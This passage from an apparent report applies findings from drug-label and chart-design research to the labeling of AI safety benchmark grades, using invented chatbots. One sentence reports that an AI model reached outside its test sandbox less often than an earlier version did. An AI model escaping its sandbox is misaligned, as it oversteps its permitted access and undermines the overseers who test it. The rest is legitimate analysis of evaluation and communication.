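|---|---|---|
| People with no relapses | 76% | 53% |
| Change in disability | Unknown | Unknown |

According to the text below the table in the box, the FDA approved Tysabri early, on condition that the results held up at two years. That was useful to know, but the size of the trial mattered too. By the rule of three, even if all 942 people had taken Tysabri and none had developed PML, an often fatal brain infection, the true rate could still have been about 3 in 1,000. Tysabri's makers soon withdrew it after users developed PML, and brought it back once doctors knew more about who was at risk.

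The box would be clearer if it gave the rate that the trial could have missed, because few patients could work that out from "942 people". The published trials tested whole boxes, number formats and explanations, and they don't show how much a line about trial size helps. According to Dartmouth Medicine (2009), the team also planned to show whether a drug's trials had consistent results.

An AI version of the box would need a replacement for the placebo column. The easiest choice would be a well-known rival's results on the same prompts, but those would only show which chatbot did better, not whether using either is safer than using no chatbot.

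### Two sentences that changed people's choices

Schwartz and Woloshin's 2011 trial is more relevant to explaining how much evidence there is, because it tested explanations of what was still unknown about a drug. They asked 2,944 US adults to choose between pairs of drugs, and gave some participants a short explanation first.

In one pair, both drugs lowered cholesterol and had the same side effects, but only one had been shown to reduce heart attacks. The explanation for the other drug, Cholestat, was that it had only been shown to lower cholesterol and that "it is not known whether it will help patients feel better or live longer".

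In the other pair, the drugs had the same benefits and harms, but the FDA had approved one of them that year and the other eight years earlier. The explanation gave the new drug's approval date and said that, as with all new drugs, rare but serious side effects may emerge once more people have used it.

| Choice | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% |
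| The older of two equally good drugs | 34% | 53% |

Without an explanation, two-thirds of people preferred the new drug, although it differed only in being new. The explanation changed many people's choices, but 47% still picked the new drug, and 29% picked Cholestat.

Another version of the explanations, which told people what to do, worked no better than the plain facts, according to the trial's conclusions as quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*. This is encouraging for an AI testing body that wants to inform buyers without recommending products. But each pair of drugs in the trial had one sensible choice, and the facts made it clear. A buyer choosing between a chatbot with excellent results in a small test and one with good results in a large test has a harder decision, and might benefit more from advice.

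The warning about new drugs would need to change to suit AI. The two drugs in the trial were equally good, but a new AI model is often better than the one it replaces. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, reached outside its test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. A warning that made buyers prefer the older model could make them less safe. An issuer could write: "Larch came out two weeks ago. It did better than the previous version in our tests, but rare problems may appear as more people use it."

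### Tumour scans and benchmark scores

Medical researchers measure cholesterol as a stand-in for heart attacks because waiting for heart attacks takes years. They call this kind of measure a surrogate outcome. In cancer trials, they often measure whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer.

A drug can improve the stand-in measure without helping the patient. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. A later trial didn't show that the drug extended women's lives, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reported that fewer than half of the cancer drugs recently given accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on preliminary evidence,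 showed a clinical benefit within five years.

An AI benchmark score is also a stand-in. It measures how a chatbot answers artificial prompts, while parents and employers care about what happens to the people who use it. Some scores are closer to real harm than others. If a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm in a test, it could easily do the same for a teenager. A grade for a company's published policies is further from real harm, because the company may not follow them.

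Medical researchers can check a stand-in measure by comparing it with patients' health across many trials. AI researchers could likewise compare models' benchmark scores with the harm users report, but they would need reliable reports from similar groups of users. The FDA requires further trials after an accelerated approval, although companies often finish them late. Issuers of AI grades have no equivalent rule, and a developer may replace the model before a follow-up study ends.

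Readers can misinterpret a stand-in even when the label defines it. Endpoints News' *Americans may not understand survival nuances in cancer brand commercials* describes an FDA study in which people watched television advertisements for invented cancer drugs. They could explain what the trial measures meant, but some still wrongly concluded that patients would live longer. Someone who understands "violation rate" could similarly conclude that a chatbot is safe for children. The label should directly rule out that conclusion: "Larch refused nearly all the hazardous requests in our test. We don't know whether children who use it come to less harm."

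### Five doubts about a cancer drug

In *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla tested five such statements on 1,105 US adults in May 2025. Participants imagined being a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer for whom two treatments had failed, and saw a table of the benefits and risks of a new drug, Zenova. They said how likely they were to take it, read one randomly assigned statement, and answered again. The last column suggests a similar statement for Larch.

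| What participants learned about Zenova | Fall in the share likely to take it | Possible statement about Larch |
|---|---|---|
| It shrinks tumours, but may not help patients feel better or live longer | 14.6 points | It refuses test prompts, but may not reduce harm to users |
| Patients may not notice an improvement | 12 points | Users may not notice that it is safer than its rivals |
| Nobody has compared it with other treatments | About 9 points (average with the row below) | Nobody has given its rivals the same test |
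| Nobody has studied it in patients of the woman's race and ethnicity | About 9 points (average with the row above) | Nobody has tested it with teenagers |
| Researchers followed patients for only a short time | 5.1 points (possibly due to chance) | Nobody has tested it in long conversations |

Overall, the share likely to take Zenova fell from 67% to 57%. The fall may overstate the effect of the statements, because no group answered twice without reading one. Some people may have changed their answer because the researchers had just told them there was more to know.

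The statements barely affected how sure people were that Zenova would work. The share who were certain fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, which could be due to chance. Perhaps a statement can give people a reason to hesitate without changing their overall impression of the product. If so, an issuer of AI safety grades that only asked readers how safe they thought Larch was might miss an effect on what they would buy.

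Cherla concludes that brief explanations improve decisions, but this study can't show that. Only 10% of people in the woman's situation are alive after five years, so she could reasonably take an unproven drug. The 2011 trial is better evidence because one drug in each pair was the more sensible choice.

A real label would often need several of these statements, and readers might stop paying attention after the first. The London School of Economics completed a survey of 3,184 US adults in July 2025 to test the effect of giving several statements at once, according to Tundra Space's registry entry *Communicating Multiple Uncertainties Associated With the Benefits and Risks*. It also registered a 2026 trial in 3,000 current or former cancer patients, with a control group that gets no information about uncertainty, according to Tundra Space's *Uncertainty About the Benefits of New Cancer Drugs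 and Patients' Treatment Preferences*.

### Why "conditionally approved" tells patients so little

Some warnings state a drug's legal status without explaining what it means for the evidence. In a survey of 1,597 people who had had cancer (Craven, 2026, *Study*), respondents read a disclaimer from proposed US legislation. It said that a drug was "conditionally approved", had not received full approval and might lose its approval at short notice. Afterwards, 55.8% believed that researchers had tested extensively whether the drug worked, and only 11.7% believed they hadn't.

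The survey had no group that saw the drug without the disclaimer, so the disclaimer may have helped a little. But the disclaimer contained no information about the trials, unlike the explanation for Cholestat. Issuers of AI safety grades use similar status words, such as "v0.5", "demonstration version" and "preliminary". Those words make sense to people who know the issuer's procedures, but a parent would learn more from "we have tested this chatbot only in English".

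Drug companies' websites aren't much clearer. *Disclosing Accelerated Approval on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* examined 26 websites for drugs with accelerated approval. About 19 mentioned the accelerated approval, but only about 13, half the total, said the drug's clinical benefit was unknown. Most used medical terms.

### The black triangle

Since April 2013, the European Union has required the leaflets of medicines under "additional monitoring" to carry an upside-down black triangle and a short explanation. A medicine gets the triangle if, for example, it contains a new active substance, is a biological medicine with little use so far, has a conditional approval, or needs further safety studies. It usually keeps the triangle for five years. Regulators know less about the safety of these medicines than of others and want people to report side effects, but they don't consider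 them unusually dangerous.

Januskiene, Segec and colleagues (2020), in *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors*, analysed a 2017 survey of 2,918 people, about half of them health professionals. Only 30% of patients had seen the black triangle that marks EU medicines under additional monitoring, compared with 83% of pharmacists. Only 36% of all respondents, and 45% of pharmacists, correctly answered a question about what the triangle and its explanation meant. Of all respondents, 20% misunderstood and a quarter left the question blank.

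Many of the people who misunderstood the triangle thought it meant that the drug was toxic or had more side effects than other drugs. Some thought the company had sold the drug without a clinical trial, and at least one person thought the triangle was a washing instruction. The researchers also counted "unknown safety profile" as a misunderstanding, which seems strict, since limited knowledge is the reason for the triangle. But they recruited participants largely through patient and professional networks, so the general public probably understands the triangle less well than the participants did.

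People who had seen the triangle before were twice as likely to understand it (48% versus 24%). Januskiene and colleagues take this as support for awareness campaigns, but the support is weak because people who know more about medicines are more likely both to have noticed the symbol and to understand it.

A black triangle would work poorly on AI grades. Developers replace their leading models so often that almost every model would carry the triangle until its retirement, so buyers couldn't use it to tell models apart. Many readers would also take it as a warning about the product, as shoppers took evidence ratings on food as a judgment of the food itself. The request for reports is more promising. An issuer could print "Tell us if Larch gives you a dangerous answer" beside a grade, with a link, as long as someone reads the reports and updates the grade.

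### Slow regulators and fast-changing products

The drug facts box did well in trials, but American medicines still don't carry it. An FDA advisory committee endorsed it unanimously, and Congress told the agency in 2010 to consider it. By 2013, the FDA was asking for at least three to five more years to decide. It then proposed a different one-page sheet for patients (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA proposes long-awaited patient medication information rule*). In July 2026, Wang and colleagues found that the FDA's existing patient guides still concentrated on harms and left out how well drugs work. European leaflets also lacked information on benefits and uncertainties.

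Drug companies write their own labels, but the FDA must approve them before the drug goes on sale. Issuers of AI safety grades can adopt a better label without waiting for a regulator, but no one is required to check what they print.

Drug labels also have the advantage that the product stays the same, so a pill that has been on sale for eight years has an eight-year track record. A chatbot may have had the same name for three years while its developer changed the model several times, so its early record may be little help in judging the current version. Trial sizes are easier to compare than prompt counts. Most people can picture 942 patients taking a drug or a placebo, but 12,000 prompts may include many variants of the same request.

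An AI label needs a sentence that drug labels don't need: "We tested version 2 of Larch in March. The company now sells version 3, which we have not tested."

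## Charts that show uncertainty

A chart can show a range faster than a sentence can, but readers sometimes misread the chart. Larch, the invented chat model, had 12 violations in 12,000 test prompts, or 10 in 10,000, and its true rate is probably between 5 and 17 in 10,000. An issuer could chart that result in several ways.

| Chart | How it would show Larch |
|---|---|
| Bare bar or point | A bar or dot at 10 violations in 10,000 |
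| Error bar | The same bar or dot, with a thin line from 5 to 17 |
| Gradient plot | A solid band from 5 to 17 that fades out at both ends |
| Violin plot | A shape that is widest near 10 and narrows towards both ends |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 stacked dots between about 5 and 17, most of them near 10 |
| Animation | A series of frames, each with one plausible rate, such as 8, then 13, then 10 |
| Icon array | A grid of 10,000 squares, ten of them dark |

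### Bars and error bars

Many people misread even a plain bar. *The Uniformity Fallacy* reports that when researchers asked viewers to draw the data they thought lay behind a bar graph of averages, one in five mistook the average for the outer limit of the data, and one in three assumed the data were spread about evenly across their range. The first mistake may depend on the method, because Reimann did not find it in *Perception of means in bar charts*. A reader who made that mistake might think 10 in 10,000 is the worst rate Larch could have.

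Adding an error bar to a bar chart shows the range, but readers can still misjudge where the data lie. The psychologists George Newman and Brian Scholl found in 2012 that people think a value inside a bar is more likely to belong to the data than a value the same distance above the bar's top. The filled area seems to contain the data, although the top of the bar only marks the average.

Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, tested whether bar charts bias people's predictions. They showed 96 people charts of an invented poll, snowfall forecast or investment, each with a red dot marking a possible outcome. Participants said whether the real result would be above or below the dot, and how likely the outcome at the dot was. With bar charts, they rated dots inside the bar as more likely than dots equally far above its top. Their above-or-below answers fitted the charted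 average in 83% of trials with bar charts, and in 87% to 89% with the other chart types tested.

The direction of this bias depends on what the issuer of an AI grade plots. If the bar shows the violation rate, the values inside it are lower rates, so readers would tend to think Larch safer than the test showed. If the bar shows the rate of safe answers, they would tend to think Larch less safe than the test showed. A single point with a line through it avoids the problem because it has no filled area.

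Readers did worse when the margin of error was in a caption instead of on the chart. In a second experiment with 48 people, Correll and Gleicher printed the possible outcome below the chart for everyone, but drew error bars for only half of them. The others had to read the margin of error in the text. People gave the expected answer 92% of the time with error bars and 62% without them, when guessing would give 50%. Yet the people without error bars were more confident. They had to combine an average from the chart with numbers from the text, which a sentence such as "between 5 and 17 in 10,000" doesn't require.

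Readers also need to know what an error bar stands for. It can show a 95% interval, a narrower interval or the spread of the data, and these can differ greatly in length. Correll and Gleicher found 46 papers with charts of averages at a data visualisation conference, and 22 of them contained unlabelled error bars. If chart specialists leave out the label that often, issuers of AI grades probably will too.

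### Gradient and violin plots

An error bar has sharp ends, which can suggest that a rate of 17 in 10,000 is possible and 18 is not. Gradient and violin plots remove these sharp ends. Correll and Gleicher's gradient plot was solid across the 95% interval and became more transparent outside it. The width of their violin plot at each value showed how plausible that value was.

In a third experiment, 96 people used these charts to judge which of two candidates would win an election, or a similar contest. They chose the leading candidate in 95% of trials, whichever chart they saw. But people who saw bars predicted bigger wins and were more confident, even when the gap could easily have been due to chance. In those cases, their confidence averaged 4.42 out of 7, compared with 4.15 among people who saw the other charts.

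That is a small improvement, and the experiment found few differences between gradients and violins. Neither chart would eliminate overconfidence in a small lead, but both would probably mislead readers slightly less than bars. The gradient seems the better choice for an AI label because readers can understand a fading edge without knowing what the width of a violin means.

### Dots that readers can count

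A quantile dotplot shows probabilities as dots that readers can count. To draw one with 20 dots, the issuer divides the plausible violation rates into 20 equally likely groups and puts a dot in the middle of each, so every dot stands for a 5% chance. About ten of Larch's dots would be on each side of 10 in 10,000, the limit for AILuminate's top grade, so a reader could see that Larch has roughly an even chance of deserving "Excellent". A school that could not accept more than 14 in 10,000 would see about two dots above its limit, a risk of around one in ten.

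Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether such charts lead to better decisions. They showed 408 people a phone app's predictions of when a bus would come. Each person decided 40 times when to go to the stop. They earned coins for time spent on something enjoyable and lost coins for time spent waiting. The coins counted towards a real bonus.

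People who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). The quality of their decisions also varied less, so the benefit wasn't limited to people who were already good at the task. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment worked nearly as well. Plain intervals and density plots, which show probability as the height of a curve, did worse.

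Some people read a written statement of the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of coming. The 60% and 99% versions worked nearly as well as the best charts, but the 85% version was hardly better than no information about uncertainty. An issuer that prints only one probability may choose a poor one, whereas a dotplot lets readers choose their own cutoff.

The experiment probably overstates how much dots would help a buyer of AI. After every decision, participants learned when the bus had come and how many coins they had won or lost, and readers of AI grades rarely get such feedback. Participants who saw the best displays improved their decisions by about 5 points during the experiment, which was roughly their final advantage over people without any information about uncertainty. On the first few tries, they may have done little better than those people.

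On a small screen, the number of dots affects how easily people can read the chart. Fernandes and colleagues report that in earlier research with the same bus app, people read probabilities more precisely from a few dots than from a density plot, but not when there were too many dots to count. People made the best bus decisions with 50 dots, but readers who get no practice may find 20 easier.

### Animated outcomes

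An animated chart replaces the range with a series of possible results. Each frame shows one value, picked at random in proportion to how plausible it is. Viewers can see how much the values vary, and if two products are shown, they can count how often one beats the other.

*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) reports an experiment in which 288 people saw invented measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater, shown as error bars, violin plots or animations. They estimated how often a vial would contain more of chemical B than of chemical A.

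| Correct answer | Average error, animation | Average error, violin plot | Average error, error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 points | 37 points | 38 points |
| 76% | 13 points | 35 points | 42 points |
| 96% | 9 points | 45 points | 54 points |
| 85% (A and B rise and fall together) | 10 points | 63 points | 60 points |

The last row is an unfair comparison because the static charts didn't show that the two chemicals were linked. The other three rows are fair comparisons, and the errors with static charts were still very large. Many people gave answers below 50% even though B had the higher average, which suggests that they didn't know how to use the charts for this question.

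For a single chemical, the three formats were about equally accurate on most questions, but animation was the least accurate for estimating the average when values varied widely. An issuer reporting on Larch alone would therefore gain little from animation. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, found that animation also helped people judge trends, so it might suit a chart of how a model's violation rate changes between versions.

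The frames should show plausible violation rates rather than single answers. Larch gives about one bad answer in 1,000. If each frame showed one answer and the frames changed every 0.4 seconds, as in the seawater animation, a viewer would wait nearly seven minutes on average to see a violation. The typical viewer in that experiment watched about 89 frames, and more than 90% of people who watched that many of Larch's answers would see no violation.

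### An average can be certain while outcomes vary

A 95% interval around an average shows how precisely the testers know the average. It doesn't show how much individual outcomes differ, and readers often confuse the two. The interval for an average extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, where

standard error = standard deviation / √n

The standard deviation measures how much individual outcomes vary, and n is the number of outcomes. More data shrinks the standard error but does not change the spread of outcomes.

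*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) demonstrated the confusion with an imaginary sport. Participants competed against an equally skilled rival to slide a boulder further across ice, for a prize of 250 Ice Dollars. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Single slides varied widely (standard deviation 15.3 metres), so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

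The charts summarised 1,000 slides of each boulder. The standard error was 15.3 / √1,000, or about 0.5 metres, so the intervals extended about 1 metre either side of each average and were far apart. Other participants saw ranges covering 95% of individual slides, which extended 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely. The researchers analysed answers from 1,743 people, and these are the averages for those whose captions described only the range in their chart.

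| Answer | Chart with intervals for the averages | Chart with ranges for single slides | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Most they would pay to rent it (Ice Dollars) | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

For people who care only about their average winnings, the correct price is the prize multiplied by the extra chance of winning, 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5. Both groups were too optimistic, but the intervals for the averages made the special boulder seem close to a sure winner. When the caption described both kinds of range, the gap in price narrowed only to 72 versus 54.

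In a second experiment with 1,830 people, the researchers also stretched the axis so that the short intervals looked small beside the spread of single slides. This lowered the average price people offered from 88 to 70, still well above the average of 52 among people who saw the ranges for single slides. An animation of single slides worked about as well as those ranges, with an average offer of 49.

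Animation was also no better than error bars showing the spread of individual outcomes when people estimated the chance of winning, which conflicts with the seawater experiment. Hofman and colleagues had first asked about the chance of winning with the standard boulder, which was plainly 50%. They suspect this easier question helped people work out that the special boulder had to do better. A short worked example beside a static chart might therefore provide some of the benefit of animation.

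*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues) reports three further randomised experiments and concludes that even experts can confuse the precision of an average with the predictability of individual outcomes.

Suppose another invented model, Rowan, had 36 violations in the same 12,000 prompts. Its range would run from 21 to 42 in 10,000, entirely above Larch's range of 5 to 17. At the measured rates, both models would give acceptable answers to at least 996 of every 1,000 prompts, but a parent who saw two lines that don't overlap might conclude that Larch would almost always give the safer answer.

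If a school system's pupils send 100,000 such prompts, Rowan would produce about 300 violations and Larch about 100, so the averages matter a great deal to the school system. The interval shows whether Larch is safer overall, which is what the school system needs to know, but it doesn't show a parent how often one child would notice a difference.

### Icon arrays

An icon array would answer the parent's question better. Two grids of 1,000 squares each, with one dark square for Larch and three for Rowan, show that Rowan fails more often and that both models rarely fail. *Visualizing uncertainty*, a guide to drawing such charts, explains that scattering the dark squares at random emphasises how uncertain a single outcome is. Grouping them makes them easier to count.

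However, an icon array shows a rate but not how well the testers know it. A grid of 1,000 squares with one dark square looks the same whether the test found 12 violations in 12,000 prompts or one in 1,000. The issuer could draw one square for each prompt, so that a larger test produced a larger grid, but 12,000 squares would each be about 3 pixels wide on a typical phone. A small grid with the range printed beneath it is more practical. The bus experiment gives only indirect support for this design, because its dots stood for possible arrival times, not for successes and failures.

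### A range on the scale from Poor to Excellent

Most AI grades use a scale of a few bands, and an issuer can draw a range across these too. The chart below uses AILuminate's rules and assumes a reference system with 120 violations in 12,000 answers. The dot marks the measured score, and the line marks the 95% interval. Hazel is another invented model, tested on only 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Violations | Poor | Fair | Good | Very Good | Excellent |
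|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 12 in 12,000 | | | | ━━ | ●━━ |
| Hazel | 1 in 1,000 | | | ━ | ━━━━━ | ●━━━ |
| Rowan | 36 in 12,000 | | | | ━●━ | |

Larch and Hazel have the same score and grade, but Hazel's line reaches into "Good" because its test was so small. The chart also shows that Rowan's lower grade is more secure than Larch's higher one. The issuer could describe Larch in words as "Excellent or Very Good", which a journalist can quote without the chart.

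Drawing all five bands equally wide makes Larch's uncertainty look large, although it amounts to about a dozen violations in 10,000. On a scale that gave each percentage point equal space, "Excellent" would take up a thirtieth of the distance from zero to the start of "Poor". Equal bands are still reasonable if the reader's decision depends on the grade, but the issuer should print the rates as well.

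Most of the boundaries are also less exact than they look. The limit between "Very Good" and "Good" is half the reference's violation rate, which is also an uncertain estimate. If the reference's true rate is between 0.83% and 1.20%, the limit could be from about 0.41% to 0.60%. A blurred boundary would show this better than a sharp line. This doesn't affect Larch, because the limit for "Excellent" is fixed.

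Nobody in the boulder experiment saw a grading scale, but its results suggest that some people would probably misread Larch's line as meaning that its answers vary between "Excellent" and "Very Good" from day to day. The caption should rule this out: "The line shows which grades Larch might deserve. A larger test would make it shorter."

### Rankings drawn as ranges

An issuer can also give each model in a league table a range of ranks instead of a single rank. For the five invented models that gave between 100 and 160 unsafe answers to 10,000 prompts, the issuer compares each pair and counts only differences too large to attribute to chance, using a stricter standard than usual because five models make ten pairs. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it. Its worst possible rank is five minus the number of models it clearly beats.

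| Model | Violations | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | ● | ━ | ━ | | |
| Birch | 120 | ━ | ● | ━ | ━ | ━ |
| Cedar | 130 | ━ | ━ | ● | ━ | ━ |
| Elm | 150 | | ━ | ━ | ● | ━ |
| Fir | 160 | | ━ | ━ | ━ | ● |

Only two of the ten comparisons are clear: Alder did better than Elm and Fir. The test can't show whether Birch is the best of the five or the worst. (The calculation assumes independent prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might separate more of them.)

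Readers could still look at the dots and ignore the lines. The seawater experiment gives some reason to expect this, because people shown error bars made very poor estimates of how often one quantity would exceed another. But the experiment used imaginary chemicals. With school league tables or AI leaderboards, people may have more practice at comparing ranks but also a stronger wish to know who won.

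An issuer could also state the comparison in a sentence. If nothing else is known about the two models, there is about a 91% chance that Alder's true violation rate is lower than Birch's. "Alder is probably safer than Birch, but the difference is small" would suit most readers better than the percentage, which some might take to mean that Alder is 91% safer. For five models, the issuer could write one such sentence for each neighbouring pair, but for fifty it would need the chart or a few groups of models that the test can't tell apart.

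### When a narrow range misleads

All these ranges show only the uncertainty due to chance in the sample of prompts. If testers gave Larch four times as many single questions, its line would shrink by about half and look more precise. But they would learn nothing about long conversations, where violations could push its overall rate far beyond the end of the line.

A neat chart could therefore increase over-trust when the main doubt is about coverage. In the boulder experiment, people took a short line to mean that the outcome was predictable, and an accurate caption only partly corrected this misreading. A note about untested uses under Larch's chart might also only partly correct over-trust.

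It would be safer to draw the uncertainty range only beside the result it applies to, such as the score on single questions in English, and not beside an overall grade when the tests left out most of the ways people use the product.

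## Whether admitting weak evidence reduces trust

An issuer that prints ranges and gaps beside its grades may fear that readers will decide it doesn't know what it is doing, or ignore the grade and choose a chatbot on price. Some researchers share this fear. Osman and colleagues have argued that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good, as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

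Readers should trust a grade less when they learn that it rests on 100 prompts. But if they also trust the issuer less, they are punishing it for honesty, and they may go on to ignore its well-supported grades. The most useful experiments therefore measure trust in the claim and trust in its source separately.

### Ranges and vague warnings

Van der Bles and colleagues did this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a warning that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average effects relative to the single figure, in standard deviations, across all four experiments.

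| Effect on | Range | Warning in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range hardly affected trust in the source, while the verbal warning somewhat reduced both kinds of trust. The difference may be partly reasonable, because the range shows that the unemployment figure is probably off by no more than 5%, while the warning's phrase "somewhat higher or lower" lets readers imagine a larger error.

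The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, in which 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers had volunteered and already trusted the statisticians, so people who are suspicious of an AI rater might react differently.

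Readers may even have remained too trusting. In the third experiment, a news story reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Although the fall could have been close to nothing, the range lowered trust in the story's figures by only 0.1 points out of 7, which could be due to chance. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the stated uncertainty didn't significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to readers. An issuer can therefore print a range without much risk to its reputation, but it can't count on readers to notice when the range is very wide.

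### Saying that the evidence itself is poor

A range expresses only direct uncertainty, but the most serious doubts about an AI grade are often about the quality of the tests. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues tested how 6,489 people in the UK responded to statements about the quality of evidence. Everyone read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die, which was 8 in 100 in the first of three experiments. Some also read that the quality of the evidence behind the estimate was high, low or uncertain.

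In the third experiment, describing the quality of the evidence as "low" reduced trust in the figure by 0.31 standard deviations and willingness to use it in decisions by 0.28. Saying that the quality "could be high or could be low" reduced both by about as much. An issuer that hasn't assessed its own evidence therefore gains little by admitting this in vague terms.

Giving a reason for the uncertainty, such as a lack of data, made no significant difference to trust. But the statistic was abstract and participants had no product to choose, so a reason might still help a buyer see that the doubt is about the testing.

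These results mostly show a desirable loss of trust, since people relied less on a number after learning that the evidence for it was weak. The experiments didn't name a source for the number, so they can't show whether admitting weak evidence would damage an issuer's reputation.

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues gave 1,959 unvaccinated UK adults one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text, adapted from a health service website, simply called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced text included trial results, side-effect rates and an admission that nobody knew how long protection would last. People trusted the two texts, and their producers, about equally.

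In a second experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a nuclear power plant. They trusted the balanced text slightly more than the persuasive one (4.92 versus 4.70 out of 7), and they also trusted its producers slightly more (4.63 versus 4.35). But the balanced text also covered drawbacks and corrected misconceptions, so its admissions of uncertainty may have reduced trust while these other features made up for the loss.

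### When the first result turns out too good

Admitting uncertainty early may help preserve trust later, when new results are worse than the first ones. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested this in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. In December 2020, they asked 2,165 UK adults about an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its effectiveness or of its risk of serious side effects. Others also saw a range, with or without an explanation of why the estimate was inexact.

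The ranges didn't make people less willing to have the vaccine. The range with an explanation made the vaccine seem slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, and this was the only significant negative effect. The explanation said that side effects could appear after the trials, so a small loss of confidence was reasonable.

Participants then learned that the vaccine had done worse than estimated. For example, serious side effects occurred in 6 people per 10,000 instead of 2. The new figures were at the pessimistic end of the earlier ranges. Among people who read about effectiveness, those who had seen a range were now more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the single estimate. The difference was similar among those who read about safety, but not quite statistically significant. Having seen a range made little difference to how safe or effective people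 now thought the vaccine was.

The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar experiment in which Batteux and colleagues measured trust in the source, which Stedtnitz and colleagues had not done. When a vaccine proved less effective than first stated, trust in a government representative fell less among people who had initially heard about the uncertainty.

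Suppose Hazel, the invented chatbot, breaks the rules once in 1,000 prompts, and the issuer reports this as 10 violations in 10,000. A larger test later finds 40 in 10,000. The issuer will look careless if it reported only the 10, but not if it wrote "probably fewer than 56". The experiments are less reassuring about cases where the new result falls outside the range, as it might if the first test left out long conversations.

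### Readers who already have an opinion

Average effects can hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were, and another 1,001 whether extreme weather had become more common. Participants then read a finding that fitted or contradicted their belief, with or without a statement that the evidence was uncertain.

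The statement made people trust the finding and its source less when the finding fitted their belief, and more when it contradicted their belief. In the weather experiment, the statement almost eliminated the link between what people believed and how much they trusted the finding.

If AI grades work the same way, an enthusiast who reads that the evidence for a chatbot's "Very Good" grade is limited will trust the issuer less, and a sceptical parent will trust it more. With a "Poor" grade, their reactions would reverse. An issuer that measured only average trust might conclude that the statement had no effect on anyone.

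Kerr and colleagues found something similar. Their balanced texts gained trust mainly among people with negative or neutral views of the subject. Van der Bles and colleagues did not find this pattern. People who welcomed immigration trusted migration figures more than people who opposed it, but admitting uncertainty affected trust about equally in both groups. Dries and colleagues suggest that the migration figures weren't controversial enough to produce the pattern.

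Distrust of the source itself is harder to overcome. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a paper on personalised nutrition, cites research in which people mistrusted claims of absolute safety more than admissions of uncertainty. It also cites evidence that where trust is already low, an admission can look like an attempt to avoid responsibility. People who distrust an AI company may therefore see the caveats in its system card as excuses, but might accept the same caveats from an independent rater.

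### When "weak evidence" sounds like "unsafe"

In the vaccine experiment by Dries and colleagues, some people read that the vaccines were not linked to Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis. Those who believed that vaccines were safe became more likely to suspect a link if they also read that the evidence was uncertain. Their reaction makes some sense, because doubting that a product is harmless means thinking it might be harmful. Every favorable safety grade has this problem, because "we can't be sure it's safe" is a warning in everyday speech. Food shoppers sometimes took even a rating of the evidence for a health benefit as a rating of the food itself.

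A simple calculation shows how much worse a little-tested chatbot should look than a well-tested one with the same good score. Suppose similar chatbots break the rules on 1% of prompts on average, and that this knowledge is worth as much as 1,000 extra prompts with 10 violations. A reader can then estimate a chatbot's true rate as

estimated rate = (violations + 10) / (prompts + 1,000)

Aspen and Maple are two more invented chatbots, both with bad results.

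| Chatbot | Violations | Score | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 12 in 12,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Hazel | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| Aspen | 5 in 100 | 5% | 1.4% |
| Maple | 600 in 12,000 | 5% | 4.7% |

Hazel's estimate is about three times Larch's, so a cautious buyer has good reason to prefer Larch. But Hazel still looks safer than the average chatbot. A school that took "little tested" to mean "unsafe" might reject Hazel for a thoroughly tested rival with a violation rate of 1.5%, and its pupils would probably be worse off. Aspen's estimate is well below its score, because its five violations could be partly bad luck. (The figure of 1,000 extra prompts is an assumption. If similar chatbots differed greatly from one another, it should be smaller, and all four estimates would be closer to the scores.)

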